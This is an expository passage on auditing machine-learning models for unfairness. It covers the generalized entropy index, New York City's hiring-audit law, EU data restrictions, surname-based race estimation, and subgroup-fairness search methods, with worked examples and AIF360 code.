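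Economists use the *generalized entropy index* to measure how unequally income is spread. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply it to the benefits that people get from a model's decisions. Each person's benefit is

*b* = decision − true outcome + 1.

A correct decision gives a benefit of 1, a wrongful refusal gives 0, and a loan to somebody who won't repay gives 2. If μ is the average benefit, the index is

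E(α) = 1 / (*n* × α × (α − 1)) × Σ [(*b*/μ)^α − 1],

with separate formulas for α = 0 and α = 1. The parameter α controls how much weight the index gives to differences at different levels of benefit. Its default value in AI Fairness 360 is 2.

In the example, Cara and Hugo have a benefit of 0 and the other eight have 1, so μ = 0.8. Each of the eight contributes (1/0.8)² − 1 = 0.5625 to the sum, and Cara and Hugo contribute −1 each. The sum is 8 × 0.5625 − 2 = 2.5, and dividing by 10 × 2 × 1 gives 0.125. If everyone had the same benefit, the index would be zero.

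Suppose a second model approves Hugo and refuses Ann, who also repaid and has no unpaid debts. It makes as many mistakes as the first.

| | First model (wrongly refuses Cara and Hugo) | Second model (wrongly refuses Cara and Ann) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Generalized entropy index | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Approval gap, women minus men | 0 | −0.40 |
| Approval gap, under 25 minus 25 or over | −0.25 | +0.17 |

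The second model approves one woman and three men, and it favours younger applicants, whereas the first favours older ones. The two metrics that don't use groups have the same values for both models. They show that a model treats people unequally, but not which people it treats badly.

For the entropy index, this is deliberate. Speicher and colleagues require a measure of unfairness to satisfy an *anonymity* condition, under which it depends only on the benefits and not on who receives them. With this definition of benefit and α = 2, the index depends on nothing but the overall numbers of mistakes. If *p* is the share of all people who are false positives and *q* the share who are false negatives, the formula becomes

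E(2) = ½ × [(1 + 3*p* − *q*) / (1 + *p* − *q*)² − 1].

With *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.2, this gives 0.125 again. Two wrongful approvals instead of two wrongful refusals would give 0.056, so the index gives more weight to wrongful refusals. When the two kinds of mistake are equally common, the index is half the overall error rate. In Speicher and colleagues' own ten-person example, one model makes two mistakes of each kind and scores 0.2, and another makes three of each kind and scores 0.3. An auditor who already has the confusion matrix for the whole dataset learns nothing more about the distribution of errors from the index.

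To find out who bears the inequality, the auditor has to divide people into groups after all. The index then splits into two parts. The *between-group* part is what the index would be if everybody received their group's average benefit, and the *within-group* part is the rest. For the first model, the result depends on the division:

| Division | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
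| Women and men | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Under 25, and 25 or over | 0.047 | 0.078 | 0.125 |
| Cara and Hugo, and everybody else | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The last row is the misclassified set again, which accounts for all of the inequality, as it would for any model whose mistakes are all wrongful refusals. Dividing the applicants into ten groups of one would also account for all of it.

The between-group part doesn't need a reference group, but it accounts for group sizes, which a simple difference ignores. Speicher and colleagues give the example of two groups that make up 70% and 30% of the people with a negative outcome. If the false positive rates are 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, the between-group part is 0.06. If the rates are swapped, it is 0.04, although the gap is 20 percentage points in both cases.

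The total is still useful for checking attempts to remove a disparity. Speicher and colleagues found that methods for making models fairer can reduce the inequality between the chosen groups while increasing it within them, sometimes enough to make the total higher than an ordinary model's. A lender that compared only men with women would miss the increase within those groups.

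## How auditors choose groups and obtain the data

The law and an organisation's own records often determine which groups an auditor can compare. Since July 2023, for example, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring and promotion software and to publish a summary. The audit must compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

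### The groups that New York prescribes

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The categories come from the form employers use to report workforce demographics to the federal government. There are two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, for a total of 23 groups.

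For each one, the auditor calculates the selection rate and the *impact ratio*, which is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. This is the disparate impact ratio with the reference group determined by the results. The auditor makes the comparison separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the combinations. In the rule's first example, a tool screens the résumés of about 2,600 people, with these results:

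| Comparison | Lowest selection rate | Highest selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women, 47% | Men, 48% | 0.98 |
| Race or ethnicity | Black applicants, 44% | White applicants, 52% | 0.84 |
| Combinations | Native American women, 41% | White men, 52% | 0.79 |

Only the combinations produce a ratio below four-fifths, and that ratio is based on 17 women, seven of whom the tool selected. If the tool had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

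The rule lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means 51 people or fewer. The auditor could therefore exclude the Native American women, whose ratio is the only one below 0.8. The published summary would still have to give their number and selection rate and justify the exclusion. The minimum group size in Aequitas can likewise leave the smallest groups without a ratio.

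A very small category can also affect everyone else's results. The rule's second example is a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Four of them, 2.4% of the data, are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, so the auditor can't exclude them. Three of the four scored high, and that 75% rate ties with the rate for Hispanic men as the highest. If the fourth man had also scored high, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have fallen from 1 to 0.75.

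In the same example, Aequitas would by default use white applicants as the reference because they are the largest racial group, although their rate of high scores is the lowest, at 37.5%. Hispanic applicants, at 64%, would get a ratio of about 1.7. The city's formula instead uses Hispanic applicants as the reference and gives white applicants a ratio of 0.58.

For tools that produce scores, the rule also prescribes the cut-off. A "high" score is one above the median for all applicants, whatever score the employer requires in practice. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and they are 16 men and four women, women are interviewed at 0.25 times the rate of men, which the required audit would not reveal.

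The law doesn't require auditors to check whether the people a tool rejected could have done the job, so the audits contain no error rates. It also doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that attributes this narrow list partly to industry lobbying. In the paper's own collection of published audits, nearly every auditor covered only the required categories. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the legal tests as a minimum, but most employers seem to have treated them as sufficient.

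### What employers published

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires for job seekers.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrides other conclusions. If two employers use the same software, one may need an audit only because it gives the scores more weight. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how it makes decisions. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a researcher who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

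Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but a low one could support a discrimination claim under other laws. An employer might decide that a fine of up to $1,500 a day is the smaller risk. The published audits are therefore probably not a representative sample of the tools in use, and their results may look better than those of unpublished audits.

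Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found that 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8. These findings can both be true because an audit contains many ratios. If each of 23 ratios had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. An auditor who checks more groups will find more failures, though some may be due to chance.

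All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex, so an audit that compared only men with women would have missed them. The 2% provision often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants from the ratios.

Auditors also disagreed about the reference group, although the rule defines it as the group with the highest selection rate. No impact ratio can exceed 1 under that definition, yet 54% of the audits contained one that did. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mostly to different views of which groups were eligible to be the reference. For example, an auditor who left out a small category because of the 2% provision might also decline to use it as the reference group.

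The law allows auditors to use invented "test data" if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases, the auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so any gap between groups, or lack of one, was due to chance. Auditors may also pool records from several employers, which often made it impossible to tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

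The city did little to correct these problems. DCWP acknowledged, in testimony published by the City of New York, that it was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination. The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's work up to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP.

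Enforcement may now become stricter. DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it has a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a new research division. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them.

### Applicants who don't state their race or sex

In 83% of the published audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. DCWP's rule requires auditors to report their number but leaves them out of every ratio.

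Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could matter. Suppose *a* people in a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* further applicants are of unknown race. If all *x* belong to the group, its true selection rate must lie between

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

In the city's résumé example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and another 250 people are of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the Black selection rate could be as low as 170/640 = 27%, if the tool rejected them all, or as high as 420/640 = 66%, if it selected them all. If the white rate stays at 52%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with 0.84 when the unknown applicants are left out.

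The 250 are very unlikely to all be Black. If they have the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 of them are. The lower limit is then 170/428 = 40%, which gives a ratio of 0.77, still below four-fifths. Across the published audits with enough information for this calculation, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second. These are limits rather than estimates, because even the second calculation assumes that the tool rejected every unknown applicant in the group. But they show that an audit with a lot of missing data can't establish that a tool passes.

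### How practitioners pick groups without a legal list

Most developers who audit their own models have no list like New York's. Researchers interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 more people in the industry. Many teams did not know in advance which groups to check and learned of a problem only when customers complained. Even developers who noticed a gap could not always fix it. One interviewee, who worked on software that recognises celebrities, knew what Beyoncé looked like but would not know what a star from Taiwan looked like, and so could not correct a shortage of images of that person.

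Commercial priorities also affect which groups auditors choose. In a 2022 study by Michael Madaio and colleagues, 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies had trouble identifying the most relevant groups and finding data on them. Business pressures also led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised people. A company that first checks its model on the groups that bring in the most revenue may never check it on those the model could harm most.

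Toolkits have given practitioners limited help with choosing groups and obtaining data. In 2021, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source toolkits and gathered practitioners' views through a focus group, an interview and a survey. According to Thirunahari, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* reported that they found compatibility problems, poor integration with other software, and inadequate documentation and support. Another team watched practitioners try toolkits while thinking aloud, then ran a survey. It concluded that toolkits should do more to help people adapt an audit to its setting and discuss it with colleagues who don't write code. Those colleagues are often the ones who know which groups are at risk.

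In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), 20 practitioners used toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario, and the toolkits' results strongly influenced what they decided. This influence makes a poor choice of groups more dangerous, since a reassuring chart comparing men and women may lead a team to release a model that it has never checked by age.

Even a team that does check by age has to decide where to divide people. IBM's credit tutorial uses 25, while an American employer might use 40, the age at which federal law begins to protect workers from age discrimination. Neither number is necessarily where a model starts to treat people differently. Suppose a lender's model approves:

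- 40 of 100 applicants under 25
- 60 of 100 applicants aged 25 to 39
- 60 of 100 applicants aged 40 to 59
- 40 of 100 applicants aged 60 or over

With an age cut-off of 40, both groups have an approval rate of 50% and the disparity is zero, but with a cut-off of 25, the rate is 40% for the younger group and 53% for the older one. Only an auditor who keeps all four age bands will see that the model approves the youngest and oldest people least often.

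Audit research has paid less attention to finding unknown problems than to measuring suspected ones. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites several studies that describe the discovery of harms as neglected. It notes that prominent audits concentrate on settings that laws and researchers already classify as high-stakes, such as hiring and child protection. The paper instead samples everyday activities to look for disparities.

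### When European law restricts the data

A European auditor may know which groups to compare but lack permission to use the data. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a bank can audit its model by sex and age fairly easily under the ordinary privacy rules, but it needs a specific exception to audit by ethnicity.

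One exception is explicit consent. People who agree to state their ethnicity may differ from those who refuse, which brings back the problem of missing data. Consent is also hard to rely on in hiring, because it must be freely given and applicants may fear that refusing will count against them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception meant for bias audits. Article 10(5) allows the provider of a high-risk AI system to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider has to meet several conditions:

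- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data, protects them with strong security and pseudonyms, and controls who can see them.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider records why it needed the data.

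In its original form, this exception excludes many who might want to run an audit. A *provider* is roughly the company that develops a system, so a bank that buys a credit model doesn't qualify. Developers of systems that the Act doesn't class as high-risk don't qualify either. The ban on access by other parties also makes it hard to give the records to an outside auditor.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, addressed some of these limits. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use AI systems and to systems outside the high-risk class. It also required only that the processing be "necessary" instead of "strictly necessary", but the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the stricter test. The difference matters to an auditor who could get a rough answer without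 sensitive data but wants to use such data to get a more precise one, so anyone relying on the exception should check the adopted wording, not the proposal.

An auditor without sensitive data can use other columns to look for clusters of people who are treated badly, as auditors did with Dutch student grants, or try to estimate the missing attribute. In the EU, an estimate may still fall under the ban on processing sensitive data in Article 9 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 also covers data that reveal a sensitive characteristic indirectly, so an ethnicity guessed from a surname would probably count.

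### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Estimation is more common in the United States, where the law generally forbids lenders from asking borrowers about race except for mortgages and a few other kinds of credit. The standard method is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for health care data. It combines US census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and on where people of each race live.

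In 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department accused the car lender Ally of charging minority borrowers more. Ally had no record of its borrowers' race, so the agencies estimated it from surnames and addresses. Ally agreed to pay $98 million.

BISG starts with the surname and then uses the address to update the estimate:

1. Look up the share of people with the surname who belong to each race.
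2. For each race, look up the share of all its members in the country who live in the applicant's neighbourhood.
3. Multiply the two figures for each race.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In symbols, P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race). The real method uses six racial and ethnic categories, but this example uses two. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. Suppose also that four in every 100,000 Black people in the country, and one in every 100,000 white people, live in the applicant's neighbourhood.

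| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Residents per 100,000 people of that race | 4 | 1 |
| Product | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Product divided by 2.2 | 73% | 27% |

The 73% estimate is higher than the Black share of people with this surname (40%) or of this neighbourhood (about 41%, if the country is 15% Black and 85% white). This is because both shares are far above the national 15%, so the surname and the address are each evidence that the applicant is Black. In a neighbourhood that is home to one in every 100,000 of the country's Black people and three in every 100,000 of its white people, someone with the same surname would have only an 18% probability of being Black.

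The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where somebody lives. It also depends on how distinctive surnames are. Many Hispanic and Asian surnames are rare in other groups, but Black and white Americans share many surnames, so the calculation relies heavily on the address to tell them apart. It can easily assign a Black family in a mostly white suburb a high probability of being white.

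### How estimated race distorts a disparity

An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. *Thresholding* assigns each person to one race, for example the most likely one, and then compares the groups as usual. *Weighting* splits each person between the races, so someone with a 73% probability of being Black counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one.

If the mistakes had nothing to do with the decisions, thresholding would make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. Of the people whom the auditor labels Black, 80% really are, and of those labelled white, 90% really are. The approval rates would then appear to be

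- 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54% for the group labelled Black
- 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68% for the group labelled white

The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 14, because each group now contains some people from the other.

But the mistakes usually do have something to do with the decisions, because where people live is related to their income and wealth. Consider 200 applicants to another lender with the same overall approval rates:

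| | Mostly Black areas | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 24 of 60 approved (40%) | 26 of 40 approved (65%) |
| White applicants | 4 of 10 approved (40%) | 66 of 90 approved (73%) |

Suppose all the applicants have surnames that are equally common among Black and white people, so the auditor can infer race only from their addresses. Thresholding labels everyone in the mostly Black areas as Black and everyone else as white, so it counts the 40 Black applicants with the higher approval rate as white. Weighting gives each person in the mostly Black areas a 60/70 = 86% probability of being Black, and everyone else a 40/130 = 31% probability.

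| Method | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Thresholding | 40% | 71% | 31 points |
| Weighting | 52% | 68% | 15 points |

The same data and probabilities give one estimate that is 50% larger than the true gap and another that is 25% smaller. The probabilities in this example are exactly right, so a more accurate census would not improve either estimate.

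Weighting falls short because it treats everybody in the same kind of area alike. Outside the mostly Black areas, the lender approves 65% of Black applicants and 73% of white applicants, but the method assigns both groups the average rate for those areas. In general, it misses any difference between Black and white people who have the same estimated probability. This is a serious weakness in a bias audit because a lender that treats two neighbours differently because of their race is clearly discriminating.

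In 2019, Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from American mortgage applications, for which lenders record race. They tested both methods using only location to estimate each applicant's race. Thresholding generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the probability required to assign someone to a race. Weighting tended to understate it. An auditor who reports a figure from only one method could therefore exaggerate a lender's disparity or miss part of it.

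Reporting both figures is better, though the true gap may not lie between them. If the lender in the example had approved only 14 of the 40 Black applicants in other areas and 78 of the 90 white ones, both estimates would stay the same because the total approved in each area would not change. The true gap would be 44 points, larger than either estimate. An auditor can detect such a case only by learning the race of at least some applicants, for instance by surveying a random sample who volunteer the information.

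## Searching combinations of protected attributes

An auditor with complete records of race, sex and age may still not know which combinations to check. Auditing one attribute at a time can miss a severe disparity, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check by hand.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that accepts only Black men and white women. Suppose 400 people apply to a lender that uses this model, 100 from each combination of race and sex:

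| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 accepted | 0 of 100 accepted | 100 of 200 accepted |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 accepted | 100 of 100 accepted | 100 of 200 accepted |
| All applicants | 100 of 200 accepted | 100 of 200 accepted | 200 of 400 accepted |

In an audit by sex, the model accepts half of the men and half of the women, so the statistical parity difference is 0 and the disparate impact ratio is 1. An audit by race gives the same result. If half of the people in each combination of sex and race would repay, the error rates also match, and the model passes all six checks in a standard Aequitas report. An audit by both attributes shows that the model accepts everyone in some combinations and no one in others. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

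A lender can overlook Black women without intending to. If it accepts too few women, it might close that gap by accepting more white women, then close its racial gap by accepting more Black men. Both disparities would disappear, but Black women would be no better off.

New York's hiring audits cover combinations of sex and race, so they would catch a model whose disparities appear only in those combinations, but they would miss a similar pattern that also involved age. Suppose half of the people in each combination of sex and race are under 25, and a model accepts applicants who have an odd number of these characteristics: being a woman, being Black and being under 25. The acceptance rate is 50% for each sex, race and age band, and also for every pair, such as Black women or men under 25. Only the eight three-way combinations have rates of 0% or 100%.

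A group's definition can set each yes-or-no attribute to yes, set it to no or leave it out, so *d* attributes define 3^*d* − 1 groups. That is 8 groups for two attributes, 59,048 for ten and about 387 million for 18. The number of records an auditor needs grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, so the main obstacle is computing time.

### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues define fairness for a whole list of groups at once. A model satisfies *subgroup fairness* at level γ (gamma) if, for every group on the list,

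(group's share of all people) × |acceptance rate in the group − acceptance rate overall| ≤ γ.

The list of groups to compare might include every combination of the protected attributes, but it can't include every possible set of people. One of those sets is the people the model got wrong, and they would always count as a badly treated group.

| Group | Share of applicants | Acceptance rate | Gap to the overall 50% | Share × gap |
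|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Black applicants | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Black women | 0.25 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Black men | 0.25 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.125 |

The lender's model therefore fails at any γ below 0.125. A γ of 0.01 would allow a gap of two percentage points for a group that makes up half the applicants, or ten points for one that makes up a tenth. For false positive rates, the formula uses the gap in those rates, and the group's size is the share of all people who belong to it and had a negative outcome.

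Multiplying by group size keeps chance from dominating the results, since the rates of small groups are unreliable. But a group whose share of the population is below γ also passes no matter how badly the model treats it. The 18 Native Americans in the COMPAS data make up 0.25% of the records. At γ = 0.005, a model could flag all or none of them and still satisfy the definition.

### Auditing as a prediction problem

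An auditor can look for a badly treated group by trying to predict the model's decisions from protected attributes alone, such as race and sex. If these attributes are unrelated to the decisions, no rule based on them will predict the decisions better than guessing. A rule that does predict better therefore describes a group that the model treats differently.

In the example, an auditor who knows only an applicant's sex, or only their race, predicts the decision correctly half of the time, which is no better than a coin toss. The rule "refuse Black women and accept everyone else" is right for 300 of the 400 applicants, or 75%. When a model accepts exactly half of all people, the two quantities have a simple relationship:

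accuracy of the rule = 0.5 + 2 × (share × gap).

For Black women, this gives 0.5 + 2 × 0.125 = 0.75, so the worst-treated group also gives the best prediction.

Kearns and colleagues proved that, for models that accept half of the people, anyone who can do one of these tasks efficiently can also do the other. In the prediction task, called *weak agnostic learning*, the learner has to find a rule that beats guessing whenever some rule of the chosen type does, even if no rule fits the data well.

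This means that auditing is also hard in theory, because computer scientists already had strong evidence that agnostic learning is hard. Under standard assumptions, no program can solve either problem for every dataset in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. This is true even for simple rules, such as "Black and female and under 25" or a weighted sum of attributes with a cut-off.

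### How hard the worst cases are

Huang and Juba (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that the difficulty remains even when the groups are large and the data follow a standard distribution. To define a group called a *halfspace*, the auditor multiplies each person's attributes by chosen weights, adds up the results, and includes everyone whose total exceeds a cut-off. In a *homogeneous* halfspace, the cut-off is zero. Huang and Juba assume that every attribute follows a bell curve centred on zero, so each of these groups contains exactly half of the population.

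They proved that, even in this simple setting, once there are enough attributes, no polynomial-time program can always find a group with at least, say, a thousandth of the worst group's unfairness. Earlier proofs of this kind needed groups with adjustable cut-offs.

The result depends on the difficulty of *Learning With Errors*, a cryptography problem. The task is to tell whether a long list of numbers is random or comes from equations that share a secret key, each with a small error added. Huang and Juba assume that this takes almost exponential time. A fast method would leave their result unproven, but it wouldn't by itself provide a fast audit.

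The hard cases in the proof are also unusual, because the decisions alternate between acceptance and refusal in bands along a secret direction through the protected attributes. An ordinary credit model is unlikely to do this by accident, although a developer who wanted to hide discrimination could in principle build one that did. The theorem concerns what happens as the number of attributes grows. Five yes-or-no attributes produce only 242 groups, which a computer can check almost instantly.

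### Why ordinary methods often work

People use machine learning even though it is hard in the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues' equivalence gives some hope for auditing too, because it applies to each dataset separately. If a common method such as logistic regression or boosting predicts a model's decisions well from the protected attributes in one bank's records, it will also find a badly treated group in those records.

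Any gap such a search finds exists in the data, but the search may have missed a larger one. Kearns and colleagues' auditor relies on linear regression and would miss the gap in the example at the start of this section, where all white women and Black men are accepted and all white men and Black women are rejected. Sex and race each have an average effect of zero, so the regression predicts a 50% chance of acceptance for everybody.

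The method can describe this group. If each applicant gets one point for being Black and one for being a woman, only Black women score above 1.5. The regression cannot find those weights in this example, but a program that checked all eight groups would find the disparity. Real data are rarely so balanced, but I would not want an auditor to rely on regression alone when there are few enough groups to check individually.

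### A game between a Learner and an Auditor

Kearns and colleagues also wanted to train models that satisfy subgroup fairness. They set this up as a game between two programs, a Learner that trains models and an Auditor that searches for badly treated groups:

1. The Learner trains a model for accuracy alone.
2. The Auditor looks for the group with the largest product of size and gap, usually in false positive rates.
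3. If the product is above γ, the Auditor adds a penalty for that group.
4. The Learner trains another model, this time trying to keep both its mistakes and the accumulated penalties low.
5. The Auditor checks the average of all the models so far, and the two programs return to step 3.

The penalties change how much each mistake counts. Suppose a group makes up a quarter of the people with negative outcomes and its false positive rate is too high. With a penalty weight of 1, the Learner counts a false positive inside the group as 1.75 mistakes and one outside it as 0.75. Ordinary learning software can handle weighted mistakes, so the Learner only has to work with the groups that the Auditor has found, rather than with millions of groups directly.

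The final product is a mixture of models. For each new applicant, the lender picks one at random and uses its decision. This helps because the models' errors can offset one another. If one model has a false positive rate of 40% for women and 20% for men, and another has the reverse, an equal mixture has a rate of 30% for both. But two applicants with identical records can get different decisions, which a lender might struggle to explain to the one it refuses.

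For one version of the game, Kearns and colleagues proved that the mixture comes close to the most accurate fair one in a polynomial number of rounds, provided that both programs always find the best possible answer. But that number can be enormous. Their formula gives about 66 billion rounds for about 2,000 records, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence. In their experiments, they used a simpler version called *fictitious play*, in which each program responds to the average of its opponent's past moves. This version is guaranteed only to converge eventually.

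### What happened on real data

The first experiment used Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 American communities. The task was to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, so a model that never predicted high crime would be wrong 30% of the time. The Learner could use all 122 features, while the Auditor could use 18 that Kearns and colleagues treated as protected, including the racial make-up of the residents and the police force, and average incomes by race. Because each record is a community, the groups are sets of communities, not sets of people.

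Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The models ranged from an error rate of 12% with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error rate of 21% with no unfairness that the Auditor could detect. Removing all detectable unfairness therefore halved the model's advantage over the 30% baseline.

A partial reduction in unfairness raised the error rate less. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) reports cutting unfairness on the same data from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a group with a size of 10%, this means reducing the gap in false positive rates from 26 percentage points to less than five.

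They also compared the method with a more conventional one that equalises false positive rates for one attribute at a time:

| Dataset | Records | Protected attributes | Did one-attribute fairness also bring subgroup fairness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | No |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | Nearly |
| Adult (census incomes) | 2,021 | 3 | No |
| Student | 396 | 5 | No |

On three of the four datasets, enforcing fairness for each attribute separately left substantial unfairness to combinations of attributes. The number of attributes doesn't explain the exception, because Adult has fewer than Law School. On the Student data, the subgroup method removed all detectable unfairness and raised error by two points. The conventional method reduced unfairness to 0.002 at best and raised error by more than three points.

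The game didn't always converge. On the Adult dataset, the error rate was still rising and falling after about 180,000 rounds. A few conventional models also outperformed the subgroup method at the task it was designed for, which would be impossible if both programs found the best answers.

The researchers measured unfairness with the same regression-based Auditor they used in training, so any group it missed would go undetected in both training and evaluation. To check for this, they limited the protected attributes in Communities and Crime to two, the percentages of white and Black residents, and tested a grid of 400 groups directly. In the model trained for accuracy alone, 61% of these groups had an unfairness above 0.02. That model most often wrongly labelled communities as violent when they had many white and few Black residents. By round 7 of training with the Auditor, the bias had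 reversed, and by round 13 it had switched back. After 1,301 rounds, no group on the grid had an unfairness above 0.0028.

That is good evidence for two attributes, but it doesn't rule out a missed group among all 18. The study also measured everything on the training data, so it doesn't show how fair the models would be to new cases.

### What AI Fairness 360 includes

AI Fairness 360, or AIF360 for short, includes both halves of this method. The `GerryFairClassifier` class runs the whole game and trains a model. The `rich_subgroup` metric runs only the Auditor and works on the predictions of any model, as AIF360's *demo gerryfair.ipynb* shows:

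```
metric = BinaryLabelDatasetMetric(applicants)
unfairness = metric.rich_subgroup(predictions, 'FP')
```

Here `applicants` is a dataset object with the true labels and the protected attributes, `predictions` is a tuple of the model's predictions, and `'FP'` selects false positive rates. The user names the protected attributes when loading the data but doesn't list privileged or unprivileged groups, as the toolkit usually requires.

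The metric returns only the largest product of group size and gap that the `Auditor` found, so a user who sees 0.02 can't tell whether the model is slightly unfair to a large group or very unfair to a small one. To find out who is in the group, the user has to call the underlying `Auditor` class. Even then the group may be hard to describe, because it is defined by a weighted sum of attributes. A manager or a judge would probably find "everyone for whom 0.4 × race + 0.3 × sex − 0.2 × age is above zero" meaningless, unlike "Black women under 25".

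According to AIF360's reference page, `GerryFairClassifier` stops the game after ten rounds by default, whereas the published experiments took thousands. The notebook sets the limit to 500, with a warning that this is about a tenth of what the researchers needed.

The other setting is a threshold of 0.5, which turns the mixture of models into fixed yes-or-no decisions. The fairness guarantee applies to the mixture, so it may not hold for these decisions. If the mixture gives everyone in one group a 55% chance of acceptance and everyone in another a 45% chance, the gap is ten percentage points. With the threshold, the model accepts everyone in the first group and no one in the second. The notebook turns the threshold off, and an auditor who leaves it on should measure the disparities again.

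### Maximum subgroup discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, take a different approach to the search. They consider only groups that an auditor can describe by joining conditions with AND, and they look for the worst one exactly. Their measure compares who is among the accepted with who is among the refused:

maximum subgroup discrepancy = the largest value, over all groups, of |group's share of the accepted − group's share of the refused|.

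In the example, none of the 200 accepted applicants are Black women, but 100 of the 200 refused applicants are, so the discrepancy for Black women is |0 − 0.5| = 0.5. Men make up half of both sets, so their discrepancy is zero.

This looks unlike subgroup fairness, but Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, proved that the two measures always pick out the same worst group. For any group,

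discrepancy = (share × gap) / (overall acceptance rate × overall refusal rate).

For Black women, this is 0.125 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The denominator is the same for every group, so it doesn't affect which one comes first.

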